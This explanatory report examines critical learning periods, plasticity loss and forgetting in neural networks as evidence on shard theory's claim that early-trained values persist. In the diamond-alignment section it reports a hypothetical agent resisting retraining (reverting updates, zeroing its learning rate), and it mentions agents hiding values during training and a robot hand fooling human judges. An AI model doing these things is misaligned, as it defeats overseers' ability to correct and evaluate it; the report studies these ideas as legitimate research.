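# Critical Learning Periods and Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks as Evidence on Durable Early Values

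## How neural networks learn, forget and lose the ability to learn

A critical learning period is a stretch of a neural network's early training in which a temporary fault in the data does damage that later training does not repair. Loss of plasticity is a decline, as training goes on, in the network's ability to learn anything new. Both bear on the AI safety question of how far later training can change any values that an AI system acquires early in training. Shard theory, an account of how trained agents come to have values, holds that dispositions formed early constrain what later training can instill. Here, a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, and a value is a disposition that steers choices towards some outcome across many situations.

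### Training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer computes new quantities from the previous layer's output, and the intermediate quantities are called features. In an image network, the early layers typically respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

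The simplest kind of training uses labels. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives the example of a collection of images, each with the label "cat" or "non-cat". A training program scores the network's guesses against the labels and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The score is the loss, a single number that is high when the guesses are poor. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) pictures the loss as a landscape, in which each point is one choice of weights and the height of the ground is the loss for that choice. Gradient descent is a way of walking downhill. At each step the program works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

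w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the weights always reflect some of the network's earlier training. But the gradient is computed only from the current examples, and nothing in the rule protects what the network learned from earlier ones.

Reinforcement learning does not use labels. A network, called an agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing but does not specify what it should have done. For this reason, *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) treats reinforcement learning as a weaker form of learning from labels. The reward may also come long after the action that earned it, which makes it hard to work out which action to credit.

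*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that each action affects the data the agent sees afterwards, and this difference matters more for the question of early influence. A bad guess about one cat photograph does not change the next photograph, but an agent that finds a small reward in one corner of a maze may keep going back there and collect little experience of the rest. Its early learning can then shape its later learning through both its weights and the experience it gathers.

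### Critical periods in animals and children

The idea of a critical period comes from biology. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for at least a month, then recorded from the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sight. More than 98% of the neurons they recorded did not respond to the deprived eye, as Voss recounts in *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (2013). Their later work with kittens of different ages showed that susceptibility began early in the fourth week after birth, stayed high for about three weeks and then faded until the end of the third month. Three or four days of deprivation within that window could do lasting damage, while very long deprivation in adult cats had little or no effect. Disuse alone does not seem to explain the damage, because when Hubel and Wiesel deprived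 kittens of sight in both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both. They concluded that the open eye had outcompeted the closed one.

Something similar happens to children born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens, in one eye. In *Human deprivation amblyopia*, Duffy, Bear and colleagues (2023) report a recommendation that surgery, corrective lenses and patching of the good eye all begin before six weeks of age. When treatment starts after four months, children's eventual sight ranges from about 20/160 (they read at 20 feet what a normal eye reads at 160) to seeing only that a hand is moving. Even good care often leaves children with poor sight in the affected eye. In the Infant Aphakia Treatment Study, cited in *Longitudinal Visual Recovery and Exploratory Neuroimaging Findings in Pediatric Deprivation Amblyopia*, 25% of treated children reached 20/40 or better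 and 44% had 20/200 or worse.

The usual explanation is that the brain controls its own plasticity biochemically. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several molecular "brakes" that limit plasticity in the adult brain, including perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules around the bodies of neurons. On the standard account, the critical period opens about a week after the eyes do. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue instead that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, and that the period is defined only by its closing and the permanence that follows.

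"Permanent" here means that normal later experience does not undo the damage, though other interventions sometimes can. Experimenters have restored plasticity in adult rodents by removing the brakes on it, and in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) repaired the effects of early deprivation in animals past the age at which ordinary treatment works.

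Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but Achille, Rovere and Soatto found in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017) that image networks also have critical periods.

### Forgetting and entrenchment

The best-known effect of training order in artificial networks is catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something else. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) attribute this to networks storing many items in the same weights, so that a change made for a new item disturbs the old ones. A network can find weights that work for both old and new items if training alternates between them, but it may lose the old items entirely if it trains on them first and then only on the new ones.

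A short formula shows when this happens. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, study language models, which are networks that predict text piece by piece. They ask how one training step on a new example u changes the model's confidence in an existing behaviour o. To a first approximation,

Δ(o, u) ≈ η ∇log p(o) · ∇log p(u)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each. The dot product compares two directions in the space of weights: the one that would strengthen o and the one that strengthens u. If they agree, learning u helps o. If they are at right angles, o is safe, and if they conflict, the model begins to forget o.

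Ren and colleagues distinguish two forms of forgetting. In a "collision", a few training examples that contradict the model's confident predictions do most of the harm. In "erosion", many small conflicts add up. In their example of erosion, a model that should answer multiple-choice questions with a letter is trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each training step makes openings such as "To solve this" a little more likely and the letters a little less likely, until the model stops answering with a letter. Leaving out the most extreme updates reduced the damage from collisions, but erosion continued much as before.

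Neural networks do not always forget what they learned first, and sometimes they perform better on it than on later material, an effect psychologists call entrenchment. Mermillod and colleagues describe simulations of word learning by Ellis and Lambon Ralph in which a network made fewer errors at the end of training on items introduced early than on items introduced later, even with total exposure held equal.

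Zevin and Seidenberg proposed a mechanism by which early learning makes later learning harder. The networks used units whose output y lies between 0 and 1, and the training rule multiplied each correction by the slope of the unit's response, y(1 − y). The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, where the same error therefore produces a correction about 25 times smaller. Training on early items pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, which makes them harder to change when the network is trained on later items.

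A simple fix is to add a constant such as 0.1 to the slope so that it never gets close to zero. In simulations by Mermillod and colleagues, the advantage of early items disappeared with this constant and came back without it. Ellis and Lambon Ralph had still found the advantage with the constant, and Mermillod and colleagues suggest that differences in the training sets may explain the conflicting results. The mechanism also depends on the type of unit and the loss function, so it does not necessarily apply to current networks.

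Mermillod and colleagues place forgetting and entrenchment at opposite ends of one scale. In this stability-plasticity dilemma, a network with too much plasticity keeps overwriting what it has learned, and one with too much stability cannot learn anything new. The dilemma usefully describes a trade-off that engineers face, but it is less satisfactory as a theory of what can go wrong, because it suggests that a network that forgets easily must also learn easily.

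### Three effects of early training

An invented example helps to separate the effects. Task A is to tell red apples from yellow bananas in close-up photographs that show only a patch of skin, so colour is the only clue. Task B is to tell round, red tomatoes from long, yellow sweetcorn in photographs of the whole vegetable, where either colour or shape is enough to tell them apart. A network trains on A until it gets 95% of new photographs right, and then trains on B alone.

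We test for loss of plasticity by measuring how quickly the network learns B. Suppose a fresh network of the same design reaches 95% after 10 passes through the photographs, and the network trained on A first needs 30. The second network may have lost plasticity, but A might just be interfering with B in particular. If the network is also slow to learn tasks that have nothing to do with red and yellow food, it has lost plasticity.

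Retention is the survival of an early-learned behaviour after later training that no longer rewards it. We measure it by testing the network on the apples and bananas again after training on B. A score of 93% means the network has kept task A, while 50%, the score expected from guessing, means it has forgotten A completely.

Path dependence means that a network's behaviour depends on the order and details of its training, not only on the total data it has seen. Detecting it requires a second network, trained on exactly the same photographs but on B before A. Suppose both networks finish with 95% on both tasks, and we then show each a yellow tomato. The network that began with A labels it sweetcorn, because it was already using colour when it first trained on whole vegetables. The one that began with B uses shape and labels it a tomato. Neither network has forgotten anything or become slow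 to learn, but they generalise differently to cases outside their training data.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define loss of plasticity as a decline in how much a model can improve on new material within a fixed amount of training. They prefer to measure it by copying the model at intervals, training each copy on a task set aside for testing, and then discarding the copy. Measuring it on each new task as it arrives would require the tasks to be equally hard. Researchers also differ in what they count as improvement. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that some networks can no longer fit new data, while others fit it but do poorly on examples they weren't trained on.

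*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) counts a drop in performance on an old task as a failure only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. If the new objective calls for a different action in the same situation, learning requires giving up the old one. Most work on forgetting concerns abilities that everyone would like to keep, but for early values the interesting case is often a behaviour that later training is meant to remove.

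The effects can also occur separately in real networks. A network may forget A completely and still be slow to learn B. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes how a network's internal features can collapse into a narrow range over many tasks, so that it loses old knowledge and learns new knowledge slowly.

The formula of Ren and colleagues helps explain how a model can both forget old behaviour and lose the ability to learn. Forgetting depends on the conflict between a new example and an old behaviour, while plasticity depends on how strongly an example moves the model's prediction for that same example, which is the case where o and u are identical. When Ren and colleagues trained a language model on about 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) from the medical database PubMed, later versions of the model were slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question answering,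 though no slower on PubMed text itself. Returning the model's final layer to its original state recovered part of the lost ability. This remedy is quite different from the one that helped against forgetting, which was to leave out extreme updates.

The opposite confusion is a greater danger for claims about values. A network that has stopped learning will keep its early behaviour because further training can't change it. If our network still scores 95% on A but never does better than guessing on B, its memory of A isn't evidence that A had any special influence. Retention is evidence of early influence only when the network has clearly learned the later material.

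To interpret any experiment on early training, we therefore need to know whether it measured loss of plasticity, retention or path dependence, and whether it affected a perceptual feature, a skill or a disposition. A kitten that cannot see through one eye lacks perceptual features. Telling tomatoes from sweetcorn is a skill, and both of our networks had it. Relying on colour when shape would work equally well is a disposition, though a very modest one, and it was the only thing that the order of training changed. It is far from being a value, because it does not steer the network towards any outcome.

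## What shard theory says about values formed early in training

Shard theory began in 2022 as an account of human values, developed mainly by Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They assume that the fine wiring of the cortex is mostly random at birth, and that the brain then learns in two ways. It constantly predicts what it will sense next, and simple inborn circuits give rewards that reinforce the thoughts and actions that came before them.

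Pope said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that language models also get most of their ability from prediction, with comparatively little reinforcement on top. He thinks the best way to give an AI human-like values is to copy the process that forms them in people, because doing so may reproduce features of human values that nobody has thought to specify.

### How reinforcement builds shards

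Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who likes juice. A hungry baby happens to sip some, and a circuit that detects sugar produces a reward. This strengthens whatever led to the sip, which at first is little more than a reflex to reach for a juice pouch when one is in view. Later the baby knows the room well enough to remember that there is a pouch behind her. She turns round, sees it and reaches for it as before, and now the reward strengthens turning round as well. After many such episodes she has a set of tendencies that lead to juice. She draws on them when she plans, and together they make up her juice shard.

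The reward strengthens the thoughts that contributed to the decision, which were about juice and not the reward circuit, since the baby knows nothing about that circuit. Turner and Pope use this to explain why most people would refuse an electrode that stimulated their reward circuits directly. In their account, people can foresee that life with the electrode would contain less of what they care about.

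A shard is also most active in situations like those in which it formed. On this view, most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but would not donate the cost of the shoes to save a distant child, because most of their past rewards for helping came face to face.

Turner and Pope call any such influence a value, including a fondness for doughnuts. In this report, a juice shard counts as a value only once it steers choices towards juice across many situations.

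Shard theory has no agreed mathematical definition of a shard, but one of Turner's readers wrote down a simple version for an agent that reacts only to what it currently observes:

π(o) = softmax(a₁(o)f₁(o) + a₂(o)f₂(o) + …)

Here o is the observation and π(o) gives the probability of each action. Each shard i gives every action a score, f_i(o), and a_i(o) measures how active the shard is in that situation, from 0 to 1. The softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities, with higher scores producing higher probabilities.

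Suppose an agent can take a path to a diamond or a path to a game. Its diamond shard is fully active and scores the paths 2 and 0, while its game shard scores them 0 and 3. If the game shard's activity is 0.2, the totals are 2 and 0.6, and the agent heads for the diamond about 80% of the time. If rewards for playing games then raise that activity to 0.9, the totals become 2 and 2.7, and the agent heads for the diamond about 33% of the time.

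This is an example of value drift, which Turner defines as a substantial change, caused by reinforcement, in the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations. Turner's real-life example is cocaine, whose enormous reward builds a shard that is active in almost every situation. In the diamond example, the diamond shard did not change. An early disposition can therefore remain intact in a network's weights but no longer control the network's behaviour.

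### The diamond training story

Turner applied the theory to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). The task is to train an AI that reliably makes a lot of diamonds, which stand in for human values because they are much easier to describe. Turner invents a story of how this training could go and presents it as plausible, not as a forecast. In the story, the AI kills everyone, which is allowed in the exercise because only diamonds count.

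Turner's story starts with a network that already has a concept of diamonds. It has learned to predict a large body of data and to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds. The developers then reward it for approaching a diamond. Because the network already has the concept, a small change to its weights is enough to connect diamonds to moving forward. To avoid teaching it to like shiny things in general, the developers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs, and penalise the network for approaching the replacement. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 of these trials.

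Turner wants this to happen early because the agent does not yet know it is in training. It cannot approach diamonds merely to earn reward while protecting some other aim, so its behaviour is a fair guide to what it has learned. The developers can also make occasional mistakes, because a mistaken reward would strengthen some irrelevant habit, such as turning round near a wall, but the diamond shard would still be much stronger than that habit.

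Next, the tasks become harder and more varied. The agent starts by walking to a diamond, and later has to win simulated chess games and solve difficult mazes in the real world. It develops other shards for playing games, gaining power and winning human approval, but every task ends with a diamond and a reward, so the diamond shard gets the most reinforcement. The developers also have the agent choose between two certain diamonds and a 50% chance of five. They penalize the first choice and reward the second, which teaches the agent to prefer the option with more diamonds on average (2.5 against 2).

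Eventually the agent understands itself well enough to predict how further training would change it. If it still cares mainly about diamonds, it will reject any plan it expects to weaken that concern, because that would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner suggests it might test updates on a copy of itself, go back to an earlier version if its values had shifted, or set its own learning rate to zero.

Developers could use the same approach to teach an early disposition to accept correction. Early in training, they would reward the agent for stopping when its overseer tells it to and penalise it for stopping when a passer-by tells it to. They would then include interruptions in every later task, so that stopping on command remained part of earning reward. The last stage works less well than it does for diamonds, because an agent that accepts correction should also accept a correction that removes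 this disposition. It could not defend the disposition against its developers without giving it up, so they would have to rely more on ordinary training to preserve it.

### Passive and active protection

The diamond story relies on a passive mechanism before the agent can reflect and an active one afterwards. The passive mechanism, which needs no awareness from the agent, is what Turner calls gradient starvation. Learning about one feature slows because another feature already explains the training signal. The diamond shard already earns reward, and Turner writes that this gives the diamond concept "job security". Suppose that acting on this concept earns the reward in 99 tasks out of 100, and that acting on some stranger concept would earn it in all 100. Only the one remaining task produces any gradient towards the stranger concept.

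In the active mechanism, the agent understands that training changes it and acts to prevent changes it does not want. Turner's account of value drift includes an unusual way to do this. Reward strengthens the thoughts a brain is having when the reward arrives, regardless of what is happening outside. If a kidnapper tried to corrupt someone by stimulating their reward circuits, the attempt might fail if the victim imagined saving a puppy vividly enough, because the reward would then strengthen the victim's altruism. Turner doubts that people can fool their own brains this well, but thinks an AI might be able to write exceptions into its own learning process.

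Studies of plasticity can test only the passive mechanism. A network that sorts photographs has no model of its own training, so it cannot try to protect its values. An agent that blocked its own updates might still have weights that were fully able to change, in which case a researcher who copied the weights and trained the copy on something new would find no loss of plasticity.

The active mechanism can preserve only the values the agent has when it becomes able to reflect. The passive mechanism must preserve the diamond shard through all earlier training, and Turner is not certain that it would. One reader suggested that the agent's wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing stopping stranger and more effective concepts from replacing it. Turner agreed this was possible.

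The reader who proposed the formula for shards also objected that job security protects the diamond shard only from other shards that do the same job, while new tasks require new behavior. When the agent learns to solve a maze, training could extend the diamond shard to cover maze-solving, or it could build a separate maze shard and make the diamond shard less active in mazes. If training kept building separate shards, the diamond shard would gradually lose its influence. Turner replied that this was a question of degree, and that people do not lose their important values when they take up a new activity. But someone with a new hobby still spends most of the week on other things, while an agent in training may spend nearly all of its time on new tasks.

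### How much the order of training matters

In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan summarised shard theory in nine theses and expressed reservations about all of them. The sixth is that an agent's final values depend heavily on the path its training takes and relatively little on the design of its network. The seventh is that developers can reliably shape those values by choosing which rewards to give and when.

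Chan accepts that some path dependence is certain. The simplest example is an agent that always chooses the option that looks best so far and starts out expecting no reward from either of two doors. If it tries the left door first and finds a reward of 1, it will go left forever, even if the right door has a reward of 10. This can happen without the agent understanding anything about training. Shard theory makes the stronger claim that nearly all current reinforcement learning methods make values highly path-dependent.

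The sixth and seventh theses are hard to reconcile. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argues that when path dependence is high, early interventions can have large effects. But a path-dependent network is also sensitive to random details of training that developers don't choose.

Chan gives the example of small networks trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks solve the problem by representing numbers as waves of particular frequencies. Four networks trained with identical data and settings but different random seeds used different frequencies. Three of them used four main frequencies, and the other used three. Fine-tuned copies of a language model can also generalise differently when only the random seed and the order of the data change.

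The network's design also mattered. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, used between three and five frequencies, while a simpler network of similar size used up to 50. These results do not refute shard theory, because a choice of frequencies is very different from a value. But they do show that the seventh thesis requires the order of the developers' lessons to have a large effect on the agent's values and the random starting weights to have a small one.

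Chan mainly objects that continued training should remove the values that early training installs. When an agent trained on many different tasks acts on a value that matches the reward imperfectly, it loses some reward, and each loss pushes the weights away from that value. As the tasks become more varied, fewer values match the reward in all of them. Turner relies on a widening range of tasks to entrench the diamond shard, but Chan would expect the same range to remove most early values. Chan makes an exception for an agent that hides its real values to get through training, which would be a case of active protection.

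The diamond story partly avoids this objection because its developers put a diamond beside every reward. Values such as honesty would be harder to protect this way, since human judges sometimes reward a convincing falsehood. Another reader of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* argued that judges' mistakes tend to follow simple patterns, and that a shard that exploits those patterns will earn more reward than the one the developers intended. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball because the human judges thought it was holding the ball.

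This reader thought that such an advantage might grow exponentially, whereas Turner expected the intended shard to weaken smoothly as mistakes became more common. For example, if the exploiting shard began with a thousandth of the intended shard's influence and that fraction grew by 1% in each round of training, the exploiting shard would catch up after about 700 rounds. By contrast, if mistakes in 1% of rewards weakened the intended shard by only about 1%, they would hardly matter.

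A longer comment on the same post questions whether large networks have much path dependence at all. As networks grow, each training step changes the weights less, and the loss becomes closer to a straight slope over the distance that the weights travel. On a perfectly straight slope the gradient is the same everywhere. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for two lessons, A and B, then one step on each leads to

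w − ηg_A − ηg_B

in either order. The order can matter only if the first step changes the gradient that the network meets at the second. The commenter notes that larger networks usually train on more data as well, which might restore the effect.

The commenter also asked why training should build on a shard that already works. Each step strengthens everything in the network that would have contributed to the right action, so a large network might keep many possible explanations of its rewards at once. One possible answer is that successful parts of the network take over components from unsuccessful parts early on, which gives them a lead that grows with time. Even so, the commenter thought it too good to be true that the quirks of gradient descent would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason to think it false, and that effective learning methods might well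 have useful properties, as the human one seems to. The reply did not address the argument about network size, which is the part experiments could most easily test.

### Objections from intelligence and heredity

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in October 2022 that the diamond training would not produce a generally intelligent agent. He thought rewards for reaching diamonds would produce a robot that moves towards diamonds and never learns to think. To make it think, the developers would have to train it in environments where success requires thought, and the rewards there would instill other goals, such as understanding the world or making good use of memory.

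Turner replied that the story already includes demanding tasks such as chess and mazes. Prediction and imitation would supply many of the necessary skills, and reinforcement learning could recombine them to outperform the people the agent had imitated. Turner also accepted that the agent would acquire many other shards, and required only that the diamond shard be strong.

Soares's argument matters for early values even if Turner is right about intelligence. Another reader suggested that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for doing science or gaining power, would have the most influence when the agent reflected on its values. These shards might form later than the diamond shard and still matter more.

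Soares adds that the outcome of reflection depends on how an agent resolves its inner conflicts. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet decide on reflection to side with the unease. Turner answers that an agent with a strong diamond shard would reject any resolution that led to fewer diamonds. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making...*, Soares writes that such training plans might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but thinks they do little to explain how to build a mind that cleanly pursues one objective. Experiments on simple networks cannot settle this part of the dispute, because it concerns agents that can reflect, but they can show whether an early disposition keeps its influence while a network gains new abilities.

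Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected later the same month to the theory's account of people. He points to evidence that values are heritable, meaning that some of the variation in values within a population is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis combined twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%, and the figure for political values is about 40%. The effect of growing up in the same family was typically negligible. The heritability of intelligence rises with age, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks this is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people build their values through experience from a few simple rewards.

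When a reader raised a similar point, Turner replied that genes can influence a value without specifying it, for instance by changing how parts of the brain learn or how they are first connected. Mathematical ability is heritable, but Turner doubts that the genome contains any mathematics. On AXRP, Pope accepted that genes give the cortex some structure at birth but argued that this structure contains little information about behaviour.

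That reasonably defends the claim that people learn their values, but it makes Chan's sixth thesis harder to believe. If modest differences in a brain's learning settings or first connections can change a person's adult values, then the design of the learner matters a good deal. The weak effect of family also weakens any strong claim about early experience. Children who grow up together share much of their early environment, including their home and parents. If these had large and consistent effects on values, the children should resemble each other more than their genes explain, though they may still have had different experiences within the same home.

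Chan points out that shard theory could be wrong about people and still be right about AI, since artificial networks start out much closer to a blank slate. But Turner and Pope's best evidence for the theory is that people acquire lasting values by this process. If Miller is right, they would need to find evidence in artificial networks instead.

### What the passive mechanism predicts

A simple experiment could test for path dependence by training a robot to fetch one of two objects. In colour lessons, the objects are a red lump and a blue lump of the same shape, and the robot earns a reward for fetching the red one. In shape lessons, they are a grey cube and a grey ball, and it earns a reward for the cube. In mixed lessons, they are a red cube and a blue ball, and the robot can use either colour or shape to choose the cube and earn the reward.

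One robot takes colour lessons, mixed lessons, shape lessons and then more mixed lessons. Another takes the same sequence with the colour and shape lessons swapped, so both have the same lessons in total and the same final stage. The experimenter then offers each robot a red ball and a blue cube.

If the passive mechanism is real, the robot that began with colour should usually fetch the red ball, and the robot that began with shape should usually fetch the blue cube. Each robot kept earning reward in the first mixed lessons by following the clue it already knew, so it had little to gain from learning the other. If the most recently taught clue has more influence, the choices will be reversed. If both robots make the same choice, the order of the lessons made no lasting difference. Either result would count against the passive mechanism.

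The experimenter should repeat the test with many sets of random starting weights. To support Chan's seventh thesis, robots taught in different orders must differ clearly more than robots taught in the same order. The gap should also persist in larger networks. If it shrinks towards zero as the networks grow, the passive mechanism may be real but will have little effect on the most capable models.

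The predictions about retention depend on what later training rewards. A disposition that continues to earn full reward should survive long and varied training, and if it fades anyway, the idea of job security is wrong. If a competing disposition earns slightly more, say on all 100 tasks when the early one earns reward on 99, Turner's view implies that the early disposition would stay in control for a long time, while Chan's implies that the competing one would eventually replace it.

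If an early disposition lasts because it keeps earning reward, it loses that direct protection when the reward stops. It could still be harder to remove if many later skills depend on it. An experimenter could test this with two robots. One learns to prefer red before a long course of varied tasks that all keep rewarding the preference, and the other learns it only afterwards. Once both fetch red equally reliably, the experimenter starts to reward blue instead. If both robots switch after about 1,000 trials, the early start made the preference no more durable. If the robot that learned it early needs 3,000 trials, and is no slower than the other at unrelated tasks, the preference may have become entrenched.

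## Image networks given poor data early in training

The best-known experiments on early training are simpler than the robot test described above. Experimenters train an image network on faulty data for a while, switch to good data, and measure how much the network recovers.

### Blurred photographs

Achille and colleagues modelled their deficit on childhood cataracts. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes including cats, ships and trucks. For the first t₀ epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training photographs), they shrank every photograph to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the small details. They then trained every network on the sharp originals for another 160 epochs, whatever the value of t₀.

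When the blur lasted beyond about the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended with up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp photographs. Another experiment kept the blur to 40 epochs but varied when it began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase of rapid learning, and little or no harm when it began much later. In kittens that lost the sight of one eye for 10 to 12 days, the harm varied with age in a similar way.

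The effect also appeared in a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and it was sharper in ResNet-18, a common image network whose shortcut connections help the gradient reach the early layers. A fading gradient is therefore unlikely to explain why the early layers failed to recover. Adding layers made the damage worse. The critical period was shorter and sharper without weight decay, a technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and grew longer and less distinct as weight decay increased. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows training and makes it harder for the upper layers to compensate for the blur, which pushes the lower layers to learn new features.

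A more obvious explanation is the learning rate. In the main experiment it shrank by 3% after every epoch, so a network that switched from blurred to clean images at epoch 100 began its clean training with a learning rate less than 5% of the original. Astral Codex Ten's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows* proposes something similar for people. Its example is a cousin who bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, hated it, and still refuses tomatoes in his 30s. If children make larger updates than adults, a bad experience in childhood could create an aversion that no adult experience is strong enough to undo.

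Achille and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing the learning rate at 0.001 throughout training. The critical period took longer to unfold but did not go away, so a falling learning rate is not necessary for it. However, 0.001 is a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate, so small steps after the blur could still be what makes the damage last.

### Flipped photographs, permuted labels and noise

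The controls matter more than the blur for the question of early values. In one control, Achille and colleagues turned every photograph upside down during the early epochs. In another, they permuted the labels, so that the network might learn to call every cat a truck. Once they corrected either fault, the network quickly reached its normal accuracy, and it made little difference how late they corrected it.

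Another experiment replaced each photograph with random noise, which the network could label only by memorising it. This did lasting damage, but less than blur. Noise carries no information about photographs, whereas blurred photographs train the network as if the world had no fine detail. The effect is comparable in animals, where rearing in the dark can lengthen the critical period and lead to milder deficits than rearing in the light.

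A network trained on sharp photographs with permuted labels still has to tell ten kinds of object apart, so it develops much the same features as usual. Its final layer scores each class using a weighted sum of those features. Training could in principle undo a swap of "cat" and "truck" by exchanging the two classes' weights in that layer, without changing any other weights. A network trained only on blurred photographs has to learn new features.

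In shard theory, changing a value looks more like relabelling images than like removing blur from them. In Turner's diamond story, the reward connects an action to a concept the network already has, so a developer who later wanted the agent to avoid diamonds would not need to teach it to see them. Permuting labels likewise changes what a network does with features it already has, and Achille and colleagues found this easy to reverse. On this reading, the blur result gives little support to durable early values, and the relabelling result is some evidence against them.

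The analogy has several weaknesses. Turner expects an early shard to last because it keeps earning reward, but once the labels are corrected, the old labelling is wrong on every photograph of a swapped class. The labels are also the last thing the network computes, so nothing else in it depends on them, while an agent might build many later skills around an early value. Finally, an agent that likes diamonds will seek them out and so gain more experience of them, but an image network has no influence over which photographs it sees next.

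Final accuracy shows that the network learned the new labels, but some trace of the old ones might still appear on unusual photographs, just as the order of training showed up only when our tomato network was tested on a yellow tomato.

Wrong labels can do lasting damage if they are inconsistent. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which each CIFAR-10 training photograph had a randomly drawn wrong label until epoch 1,000 and the correct one afterwards. The networks eventually fitted the correct labels almost as well as usual, but they remained worse at classifying new photographs. If a permutation relabels every cat as a truck, whatever cats have in common still predicts the label, but if each cat gets a random label, the network has to memorise them one by one. The wrong labels also stayed in place far longer than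 the deficits in Achille and colleagues' experiments, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the comparison suggests that early training does lasting harm when it prevents a network from developing useful features, and that wrong responses to good features are much easier to correct.

### Fisher information

To see what happens inside a blurred network, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly its predictions depend on its weights. If the weights change by a small amount δw, the predictions change by an amount roughly proportional to

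δw · Fδw

where F is the Fisher information matrix. A weight with low Fisher information can change a lot without affecting the output, so F acts as a measure of which connections the network really uses. The full matrix is too large to compute, because it has one row and one column for every weight. Achille and colleagues mostly used its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

tr(F) = E_x E_y ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

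To estimate the trace of the network's Fisher information matrix, a program takes a training photograph x and draws a label y at random from the network's predicted probabilities p_w(y|x), without using the correct label. It then computes the gradient of log p_w(y|x) with respect to the weights w, squares the gradient's length, and averages the result over many photographs and labels.

A network with a single weight w shows how the trace behaves. Suppose it answers "cat" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradient is 1 − p when the drawn label is "cat" and −p when it is not, so the average square is

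p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Fisher information can fall simply because a network has become confident, since it depends on a quantity that shrinks towards zero as confidence grows. The same shrinkage slowed learning in Zevin and Seidenberg's networks.

In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the trace rose steeply during the first epochs, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy was still improving slightly. The harm done by a 40-epoch blur rose and fell at about the same times. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network forms its strong connections during the rise and afterwards loses the ability to redistribute them, a loss they call one of "Information Plasticity". When the images were blurred early in training, the trace was higher than normal and stayed high after the blur ended. They suggest that the network had to memorise photographs that were too blurred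 to classify.

Early blur also changed which layers the network relied on. A network that saw only sharp photographs relied mostly on its middle layers (the third to fifth), which handle structures of intermediate size. If the blur lasted until epoch 100, most of the information moved to the sixth and seventh layers and stayed there after the sharp photographs arrived. If the blur ended earlier, the sixth layer quickly lost information and the middle layers gained some. Upside-down photographs left the usual distribution unchanged. Noise shifted it towards the lower layers, which may be why networks recover from noise more easily. After a long early blur, the first layer had only smooth filters and never developed the finely patterned ones that pick out small details.

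These results fit the idea that the networks first trained on blurred images lacked certain features. They are weaker evidence that the networks had lost plasticity in general, because showing that would require a test on an unrelated task.

### Regularisation that matters only early

Early training can have lasting effects even when the data has no faults. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) varied the timing of regularisation, which means techniques that help a network do well on new examples instead of just memorising old ones. They used weight decay and data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training photographs.

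Networks trained with weight decay for only the first 100 of 200 epochs did about as well as those trained with it throughout. When weight decay began at epoch 50 and continued to the end, the error was 7% instead of 5%. A 50-epoch window of weight decay improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it began at the start of training, but by only 0.24 points when it began at epoch 50. The timing of data augmentation made less difference.

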